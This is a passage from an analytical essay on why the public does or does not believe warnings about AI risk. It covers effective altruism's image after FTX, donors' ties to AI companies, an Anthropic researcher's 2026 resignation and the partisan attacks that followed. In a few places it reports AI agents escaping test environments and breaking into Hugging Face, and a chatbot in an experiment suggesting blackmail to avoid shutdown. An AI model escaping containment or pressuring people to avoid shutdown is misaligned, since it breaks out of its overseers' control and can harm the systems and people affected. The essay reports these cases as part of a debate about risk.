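The worst scandal was a financial fraud unrelated to AI. In 2012 MacAskill persuaded a student named Sam Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Bankman-Fried became a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and in 2022 its Future Fund began making grants to longtermist causes. Ahmed and colleagues credit this money with helping to move worries about existential risk from AI into the mainstream. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Bankman-Fried is now serving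 25 years in prison for fraud.

Effective altruists had presented themselves as unusually good at judging consequences, but they had celebrated a donor who was stealing from the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. The fraud is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but people could reasonably ask what else effective altruists had misjudged. Some also blamed the philosophy itself, since a person who thinks only results matter may talk himself into fraud for a good cause.

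Torres also accuses the movement's leaders of hypocrisy, comparing them to televangelists. While promoting his book, MacAskill was presented as someone who gives away half his income, yet a group he co-founded spent what Torres puts at $18.5 million on an Oxfordshire estate for events. Defenders of the purchase thought it might pay for itself by attracting talented people, but it is hard to explain to someone who was told the money goes to mosquito nets.

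It's hard to say how much damage all this did. Less than two weeks after the bankruptcy, one writer said in Splice Today's *Choose Your Isms Carefully* (2022) that he had been a longtermist for about three months. He had reviewed MacAskill's book favorably in August and still believed its basic point about future people, but he no longer wanted to call himself a longtermist. He seems to have separated the idea from the group quite easily.

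The general public may hardly have noticed the collapse. In Rethink's British survey, published two years later, people who had read a description of effective altruism liked it about as much as they liked action on climate change. No matching survey exists from before the collapse, so their opinion could have fallen, but a ruined reputation would probably have shown up. The damage was more likely among journalists, officials and donors, who knew who Bankman-Fried was and who matter more to a movement that wants new laws.

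### Two essays from September 2026

Talking Points Memo published Marshall's essay on September 17, nine days after Coxon resigned. Marshall normally writes about American politics and admits that he has no expertise in AI. He thinks the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism mix "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and it gives him a lot of pause that so many people who expect catastrophe come from that world. Like the outsider described earlier, he can't check the argument, so he looks at the people making it. He trusts them less because of their other ideas, but he warns against concluding that AI must therefore be fine.

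In *EA Safety* (2026), published the same day, Venkatesh Rao writes from a very different position. He has known rationalists for almost 20 years, counts several as friends and says their integrity equals or exceeds his own, but he criticizes how they think. Someone who moves from 60 to 80 percent confidence is expressing doubt within a model. It's harder to doubt the model itself, for instance by asking whether a different moral tradition might reveal something that no probability can capture. Rao thinks the movement is very good at the first kind of doubt and bad at the second. He wants others to keep it in check as it gains power over AI.

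Some members do distrust their own numbers. Lifland treated causes as roughly tied even when his estimates of their value differed by a factor of ten or more. Rao could reply that Lifland was still comparing everything by cost per life, the kind of model Rao wants people to question. But Rao's criticism is harder to test than he allows, because he applies it to what he calls the "EA formation", which has no clear boundary and covers philanthropy, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He can count anyone who seems too confident as a product of it and treat everyone else as an exception.

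### When it is fair to judge the group

Defenders of AI safety often call this sort of criticism guilt by association. They are right when the critic could have examined the argument instead. If Yudkowsky claims that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, his clothes and friends have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

People often rely on how many experts agree, so it matters whether those experts reached their views independently. Suppose each independent warning doubles the odds that a danger is real. A listener who starts at 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) and hears from three people who reached their views separately should move to odds of 8 to 9, or about 47 percent. If all three got their view from the same forum post, their warnings count as roughly one, and the odds rise only to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. A close community can therefore make a claim look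 better supported than it is, even if everyone in it is honest.

Some of the warnings come from scientists who built their careers outside effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, has said that machines smarter than people are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. A critic who dismisses the movement still has to explain why these scientists agree with it about the risk.

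In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi Olvera, a former diplomat, objects that critics focus on an unrepresentative part of the movement. She points to the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose recommendations have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Effective altruists have also paid for work on malaria vaccines and on removing lead from paint. Within AI safety, most of the people she knows work on narrow problems such as cybersecurity and computer chips. She says that only one wing of the field thinks AI is more than 50 percent likely to wipe out humanity, and that this wing gets the attention.

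Olvera is describing her own acquaintances, but Alexander gives a similar account of the field, with most people's estimates between about 5 and 30 percent. Olvera also suspects that many of the most outspoken people privately think the chance is smaller than they claim, and express certainty to spur others to act. She bases this on conversations, so it may be wrong. If she's right, these people are risking the credibility of colleagues who never exaggerated.

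### What a fringe is good for

In 2014, Hurford suggested that 80,000 Hours not talk much about AI risk. If everyone had followed that advice, effective altruism might have been better liked, but fewer people would have been working on AI safety when ChatGPT appeared, which would have been a serious loss. Yudkowsky had founded his institute about 14 years before Hurford wrote, which a group trying to avoid looking foolish wouldn't have done, and for most of that time few academics were willing to work on the subject.

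Hurford changed his mind. In 2022 he wrote that people had taken his post more seriously than he wanted, and that the movement now had enough credibility for "keeping EA weird". He thought its weirdness was an asset because it had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. The collapse of FTX later that year made the movement's credibility look less secure, but it didn't affect his point about how those subjects had gained attention.

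A radical group might also help moderates by making them look reasonable, which researchers call a radical flank effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

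Yudkowsky and Soares's demand for a ban on superintelligence is radical, but writing a book and talking to politicians are ordinary tactics. The experiments therefore give their allies little reason to think that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a modest safety bill look better. It might do so anyway, since a legislator who has just met someone demanding a ban may find an independent safety test mild by comparison. But the legislator may instead decide that everyone who worries about AI is equally radical.

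Violence is the clearest example of a radical tactic, and the safety movement has rejected it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the reaction to an attack by someone influenced by "doomer" writing. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, condemned the attack and all forms of violence and intimidation, while some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated the attack. The article argues that the attack may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Even if an experiment found that such an attack made moderates look better, the attack would still be wrong, and real voters might blame the whole movement.

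### New names

Many people in AI safety now avoid the older labels. Open Philanthropy, long the best-known funder connected with effective altruism, is now called Coefficient Giving. The new name is weak evidence of distancing, since the old one didn't mention effective altruism either. Students at Harvard and MIT run AI safety groups whose names don't mention effective altruism. Olvera says that many people who work on specific problems would now rather not be called "AI safety".

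A new name makes sense when a group has really changed. A student who worries about AI and has no opinion about charity shouldn't have to join a charity movement first. Longterm Wiki's *EA and Longtermism* summarizes a similar point Zabel made about outreach, that the labels put off people who would otherwise help. A group that studies chip security also shouldn't be blamed when a cryptocurrency exchange fails, and keeping the causes separate limits the damage from future scandals.

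A new name may look like a disguise. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, and a reporter who discovers that money behind a neutral-sounding group has a better story than one who was told about it at the start. Government officials have also attacked the movement, which gives people more reason to look into its funding. Transformer's article about the field's insularity discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. Disclosing funding this way probably protects a group better than changing its name.

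### How recruits arrive now

A better way to avoid looking like a sect is to recruit from a wider pool. Zabel acknowledged that few of the people working full-time on existential risk in 2022 had come to it through concern about the danger alone. The field has grown a great deal since then. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Olvera says the field has built its own recruitment programs, that many people join because they care about AI and not because of effective altruism, and that AI safety is becoming a separate movement in practice.

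Academic publishing has changed too. Silva found that safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of those accepted at the ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 a year to about 1,300. Reviewers at ordinary machine learning conferences accepted most of these, so academics can hardly still regard the whole subject as fringe. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the field has broadened its perspectives, for example to the technical side of AI governance, in response to critics who found it ideologically uniform.

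None of these figures shows how people first came to care about AI. Some of the new MATS applicants may have spent years in effective altruism, and others may just want a job in a booming industry. MATS could settle much of this by asking every applicant where they first heard about the risk and whether they considered themselves effective altruists at the time.

Growth should make the field less odd on average, if the newcomers are ordinary. In the invented example, 20 people in a group of 100 wanted to be frozen after death. If 1,900 people join from the general public and about 38 of them want the same, the total is 58 out of 2,000, or roughly 3 percent. But the original 100 have the most experience and are likely to run the organizations, so journalists who want to know who is behind the warnings about AI will mostly interview people from that group. Funding has also broadened less than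 membership, since a small circle of donors close to effective altruism still funds much of the training, including MATS.

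## Who gives the warning, and what makes it believable

Since 2023, many people have heard AI companies warn that AI could cause human extinction. These companies know the technology better than almost anyone, and they also make money when it sounds powerful.

### Competence and honesty

A speaker needs both competence and honesty to be credible, and can have one without the other. A mechanic who says your brakes are about to fail probably knows more about brakes than you do, but you may wonder whether he just wants to sell you new ones. Your neighbor has no reason to lie about your brakes but may know nothing about them.

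Speaking against your own interest usually makes you more believable. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. A cigarette maker who announced in 1950 that smoking causes cancer would have been convincing for the same reason.

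Only 24 percent of Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac, even though a company that warns that its own product could kill everyone should be convincing. Unlike a cigarette company's warning, an AI company's warning may not be against its own interest. Telling people that cigarettes are deadly doesn't make them smoke more, but an AI that could outwit all of humanity could presumably also do useful work, so the warning may attract customers.

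In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished between suspecting that a speaker isn't saying what he believes ("reporting bias") and suspecting that his position has distorted what he believes ("knowledge bias"). Critics accuse AI companies of both biases.

### The charge that doom sells

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, made the best-known recent version of the charge that warnings of extinction are a sales pitch. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) points out that AI is extremely expensive, that its business model is still speculative, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. He argues that investors will pay such prices only for the most powerful technology in history, and that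 a technology that could end the species sounds that powerful. He also notes that the 2023 pause letter contained much the same plea as the warnings of September 2026, and that hundreds of billions of dollars were invested in between.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the fear inside the companies was no marketing stunt. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but answers that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. This makes the charge easier to defend but also less damaging, because a warning that helps sales doesn't show that the speaker is dishonest or that AI is safe.

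Philip Ball mainly doubts the companies' judgment. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and that these men now seem to believe it. He was dismayed by how readily journalists covering Coxon assumed that the people who make a technology must know what it will do. He has a point, since knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on whether governments could contain it. But this applies just as much to engineers who say there is nothing to worry about.

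Ball is less convincing when he says the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. His own examples of earlier warnings include Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who weren't selling AI. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC program *Newsnight* that a risk of more than 10 percent within a decade was "not unreasonable".

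### How to tell marketing from alarm

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but admit in private that they are afraid. This is hard to explain as marketing, because executives who talked about extinction only to impress investors would be calmer in private than in public. Coxon is only one witness, though, and internal messages that came out in a lawsuit would be better evidence.

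Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the ones he describes, AI organizes a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. If companies thought doom attracted customers, they would presumably mention it in their ads. Serazio could reply that talk of doom is aimed at investors, who don't choose shares by watching commercials. But a company selling shares has to list the risks anyway, so a mention of extinction in its prospectus would also be weak evidence that it uses doom as a sales pitch.

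What people give up is usually better evidence than what they say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He had just published an essay on pacing AI development, which said that pacing did not mean halting model training. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon, in a talk at Stanford that November, said the leading labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave in large numbers.

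If he is right, the companies' statements are partly insincere, but many of their employees must be genuinely worried, because otherwise the companies would have no one to appease. The charge that these warnings are a sales pitch may therefore apply to a company's public statements but not to its researchers.

An executive who warns about AI while continuing to build it may still be sincere, because he may think that someone more reckless will get there first if he stops. Supporting a binding law that stops everyone would be better evidence of sincerity, since it would remove that reason to continue. The law would have to hurt the leading companies, for example by capping the computing power they can use for training, because a large company might welcome paperwork that only its smaller rivals can't afford.

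Until there is better evidence, it is sensible to give a company's warning little weight. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not it believed in the danger, the warning should not change your estimate of the danger. It would be evidence that the danger is fake, as some people believe, only if companies were more likely to warn about dangers that don't exist than about real ones, which is implausible.

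### Effective altruism's stake in the industry

Warnings from people who don't work for AI companies can also have ties to those companies, because many of the groups that warn about AI get money from people who own part of them. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead.

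The worry about handing over the future is that people who judge outcomes by total well-being might accept a world of happy machines with no humans. Dan Hendrycks, whose center published the 22-word statement on extinction, has made a similar charge against utilitarians at AI companies, in the magazine that published Williams.

The AI safety movement has financial ties to AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* names Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, as early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated an OpenAI security breach. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of AI safety funding, which could reach $40 billion a year, depends on two stock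 market listings.

A law that stopped Anthropic from training larger models would probably make its shares less valuable, leaving donors who own them with less to give. Even an honest researcher who wants a grant from these donors may never get around to proposing such a law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticized its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates don't raise the alarm to help the labs, but that many are at real risk of being too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to suggest anything that would badly hurt them.

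Effective altruists had offered some answers before Williams wrote. Olvera points out that the movement was also the first big funder of the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which has nothing to do with AI companies. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Amodei now denies any link to the movement, although people consider him a key figure in its early days. A better answer is that some of the harshest proposals, including Yudkowsky and Soares's ban on superintelligence, come from people close to the movement, so money hasn't silenced everyone.

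Other critics think the movement is doing far too much to slow the industry down. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, a piece in the conservative Stanford Review, accuses a network of effective altruists of engineering public support for a government-enforced slowdown. On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly funding other effective altruists. A movement this large could contain people who fit each description, but as a whole it can't be both controlled by the industry and stifling it.

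The conflict of interest would be easy to reduce. Donors could sell their shares in AI companies before funding work on AI policy, and groups that take the money could disclose what their donors own. People would find a sale convincing because the donors would be giving up any later gains.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon, then 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

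His claims were narrower than most of the headlines. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would have to cut corners. The headline on that interview called him a whistleblower, but he hadn't revealed any wrongdoing.

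Coxon mostly revealed what his colleagues believed. He was well placed to know this, and they could easily have contradicted him. Instead, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

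Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, because employees have to stay six months before they own them and he left after four. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he still had shares in OpenAI. If warnings of doom really help sell AI, his may have raised the value of those shares, but the slowdown he wants would probably lower it. So it's unclear whether he stands to gain or lose financially from his warning.

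The post spread very widely. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills reports 115 million views the next day, which is a smaller claim because one person can view a post several times. The pseudonymous blogger paddo put the count at 169 million by September 13. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over safety had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation from Anthropic about 1 million.

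Paddo thinks Coxon did so much better because current employees confirmed what he said. That probably helped, but Amodei's agreement can't explain much of it, because the count had already reached 169 million the day he gave it. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was old and that people had finally become scared enough to believe it. OpenAI and Anthropic had each given them a reason to be scared that summer by admitting, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. With only one resignation of this kind, we can't separate these explanations.

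Some critics attacked the message. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon hadn't told people what to do. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban on making models more capable, but an ordinary reader can't impose one.

Others criticized Coxon himself. Tenbarge stressed that he had reportedly been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long wanted to build artificial general intelligence, says that Coxon was a fellow at a "college of political technology" in London in 2021 and received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Goertzel concedes that the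 exact figure is "online gossip" and that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. He objects that the public heard about a programmer who became alarmed by his work, when Coxon had been worried about AI before he worked on it.

If that's true, his testimony is weaker, because someone who joins a lab already worried may have seen nothing new by the time they leave, while someone who joins unconcerned and leaves terrified has probably seen something alarming. But the labs had three years to reassure him and didn't. His colleagues' agreement also still carries at least some weight, though Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic, so the two men's views may not be independent.

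The announcement also shows signs of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, which it probably was. Wang sees a larger operation that included an open letter from 1,300 employees of the leading labs, partly because one organizer of the letter had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum and spoke at a conference in 2016. People who want to change a law generally do coordinate, but that doesn't make the message false. The Trump administration joined the attack on effective altruism that month (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

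By November, Coxon had a more specific request. He told about 200 people at Stanford that no more than 5 percent of AI computing power should go to training new models, and that an international agency should monitor chips to enforce the limit. He was less practiced as a campaigner. He called political activism "kind of cringe", thought most of the public opposed AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change, and told students that those with technical skills had about a year left to contribute at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This advice was odd because he had just accused both labs of gambling with everyone's lives. Despite the millions of views, he said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

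### An incident instead of an executive

The research firm Engagious found signs that an event can persuade people whom executives can't. It held dial tests, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it. The first round was on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second was on August 13 and 20.

In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. According to Engagious, liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For August, the firm replaced that argument with an account of how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This time, both groups were persuaded that catastrophic risks were plausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many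 were horrified.

These were small group sessions with no control group, so they can't show how large the effect was or whether the incident caused it. The script had also changed in other ways. The August version admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were already thinking it (participants went on to mention *The Terminator*, *2001* and several episodes of *Star Trek*). That version also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't convinced AI users, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. In a group session, one horrified person can also easily influence the others.

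Still, the result makes sense. Accepting a warning from Altman requires trusting him, but believing the story about Hugging Face takes much less trust, because two companies disclosed it and neither looked good. A listener who suspects that Altman exaggerates AI's powers to raise money has less reason to think he would invent a break-in that made his company look careless.

But an account of a hack is only evidence that AI agents can get out of a test and do damage. The executives warned that a later system could kill everyone, and someone who accepts the account still has to be persuaded of that. The story may have made the larger claim feel true without adding much support for it.

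Advocates may not need the larger claim. In the July sessions, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, while some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules. A rival script about AI's benefits did badly with both groups. People didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, so they weren't just accepting every claim they heard about AI.

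### Creators as messengers

Some safety groups have started to work through people whose audiences already trust them. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley for the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program that supports experienced online creators. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output during the program to AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One of the dozen or so fellows used to make videos about romance novels.

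Other groups pay for videos directly. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

A creator may know less about AI than an engineer at Anthropic, but viewers have often watched her for years and have some idea of whether she tells the truth. She can also reach people who would never read LessWrong. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, has an audience that is about 70 percent women and includes many people from the African diaspora, and she talks about AI mostly in terms of jobs.

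Paying a creator to give the warning puts some of her viewers' trust at risk. Viewers who learn that an advocacy group sponsored a video may wonder whether the money influenced what she said. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow and did a paid post with ControlAI, handled this unusually well. He also interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel, without sponsorship, and said he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". This is good evidence that the payment didn't dictate his opinions.

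Chasing views can also make warnings less believable. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper. It went on to get 10 million views. The detail was real, but a viewer who clicks on "murder" and learns that nobody died may be slower to believe the next video. View counts don't measure whether viewers felt cheated.

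### False alarms and missed forecasts

A speaker's record also affects whether people believe her. Critics can point out that people have been predicting disaster from AI for years and that it hasn't happened. Researchers who study disaster warnings call the loss of trust after false alarms the "cry wolf" problem, and they disagree about how serious it is.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. But Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that Hurricane Bertha, which had threatened coastal South Carolina and then missed, had little effect on whether residents left when Hurricane Fran approached two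 months later.

In a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. People made worse decisions when the advice gave very many false alarms, but slightly reducing the number made no clear difference. They made better decisions and followed the advice more often when it included the probability of frost. Someone who says there's a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may therefore keep more trust after a decade without one than someone who said it would happen.

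A forecaster who put the risk of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent would deserve to keep her credibility if the decade passed without one. She gave that outcome a 90 percent chance, while someone who put the risk at 95 percent gave it only 5 percent, so the odds that hers was the better forecast of the two should rise 18-fold. She loses almost nothing against a skeptic who put the risk at zero, because he gave the quiet decade a 100 percent chance and she gave it 90. The quiet decade therefore wouldn't show that the skeptic was right all along, though many people will probably say it did.

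Predicted dates make this credibility problem worse. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills humanity around 2030. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was more likely when it came out. The Guardian's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (January 2026) reported that the group now expected AI to do its own coding in the early 2030s, and superintelligence around 2034. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but the group had put a year in the scenario's title, which is the part people remember.

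Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, put it at about 2.3 percent, and AI experts put it at about 8.6 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. This is only one question, and unlikely things sometimes happen, but it is a reason to doubt that predictions about AI always overestimate how fast it will advance.

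Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves could still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone, and no forecast of extinction has reached its date yet. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if 2030 passed without a catastrophe. But most people who saw his post will probably remember the date without the qualifier.

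## How AI risk became a party label

On September 14, 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Trump told Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, that robots wouldn't take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports these remarks and a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism".

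Most people who saw the post had probably never had an opinion about effective altruism. They learned from it which side Trump was on, and that is enough for many voters to form an opinion.

### How an issue gets a side

Few people have time to study AI policy, but most know which politicians they like. When those politicians attack something, their supporters learn what their side is supposed to think. Political scientists call this signal a party cue.

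The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2003 how strong party cues can be. He gave students a welfare proposal that was either generous or strict. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported the proposal, they mostly followed their own party, whatever the proposal contained, and still thought they had judged it on its merits.

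Public opinion on climate change split by party in a similar way. In 1997, Gallup found that a little under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had begun to have effects. By 2008, about three in four Democrats thought so, compared with about two in five Republicans. The gap opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced.

A label like "doomer" speeds up the partisan split over AI risk because it's easier to remember than a policy. Its meaning also depends on what people think of Trump. To those who trust him, a doomer is someone who wants to hold America back, but those who strongly dislike him may think better of a person who is called one.

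### From "doomer" to "effective altruist"

"Doomer" was mostly an insult for individuals until Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, applied it to an organized enemy. Fortune (2025) described the day Trump signed his AI action plan in July 2025 as a victory lap for "accelerationists", led in Washington by Sacks. By November, Sacks was attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that this "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate (Fortune, 2025).

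Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The poll can't show what caused this difference, because the two countries also differ in their news media, recent economic growth and public trust in technology companies. He would have needed to show that American opinion changed where the money was spent.

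The attacks of September 2026 came from more senior people and named effective altruism. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Forlini quotes, accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in memes.

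A memo then began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House had written it. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried.

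The accusation about hypothetical people is an attack on longtermism. It makes some sense against an advocate who talks about trillions of future lives, but very little against one who says AI could kill everyone now alive, Americans included. The longtermist framing therefore gives opponents a line of attack that the extinction framing doesn't. But the memo could avoid the extinction argument, because it was about who the advocates were and hardly discussed whether AI was dangerous.

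According to Curi and Caputo's sources, Trump's surrogates targeted Anthropic's Dario Amodei because his politics as well as his focus on safety made him an easy foil. The choice had little to do with what he had said about AI, since Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for slower development too. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird".

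Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. The memo named them both anyway, along with Daniela's husband, who once ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety. Denials do little good when opponents can point to family ties like these.

Effective altruism was already an easy target for Republicans. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which about 70 percent of its members leaned left and their average age was 32. Some members have argued for open borders. Attacking the movement is also simpler than explaining why the government shouldn't test powerful AI models.

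The left also attacks effective altruism, for almost opposite reasons. Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (New Republic, 2026) that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous. So the label has no fixed party, since conservatives can associate it with veganism and open borders, and socialists with billionaires.

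### The movement's reply

Effective altruists were slow to answer in public. Abi Olvera, the former diplomat who has defended effective altruism, complained on October 8 that much of the movement wasn't speaking up. On October 20 the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, replied to the Defense Department's post. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) pointed to the $1.4 billion donors had directed to charities through GiveWell. He also said that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it, whereas Trump's net approval was minus 26.

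That comparison isn't fair, because people who know what effective altruism is are probably friendlier to it than everyone else, and Trump's rating comes from the whole public. Singer's first point is better, because a group that pays for malaria nets is hard to describe as one organized to frighten people about AI.

The fullest reply came from Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, in an AFP report that eNCA published on November 9, after the midterm elections. He said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to be more open. He said AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has received much more money for years.

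Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader may be healthy for the movement, but it makes answering a president harder. The Defense Department made its point in four words, and nobody in the movement was responsible for replying that afternoon.

Robinson's answer is also a better defense of effective altruism than of AI safety. A voter who accepts it will think more kindly of people who buy malaria nets, but still won't know whether the government should test AI models before companies release them.

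### Whether the attacks opened the gap

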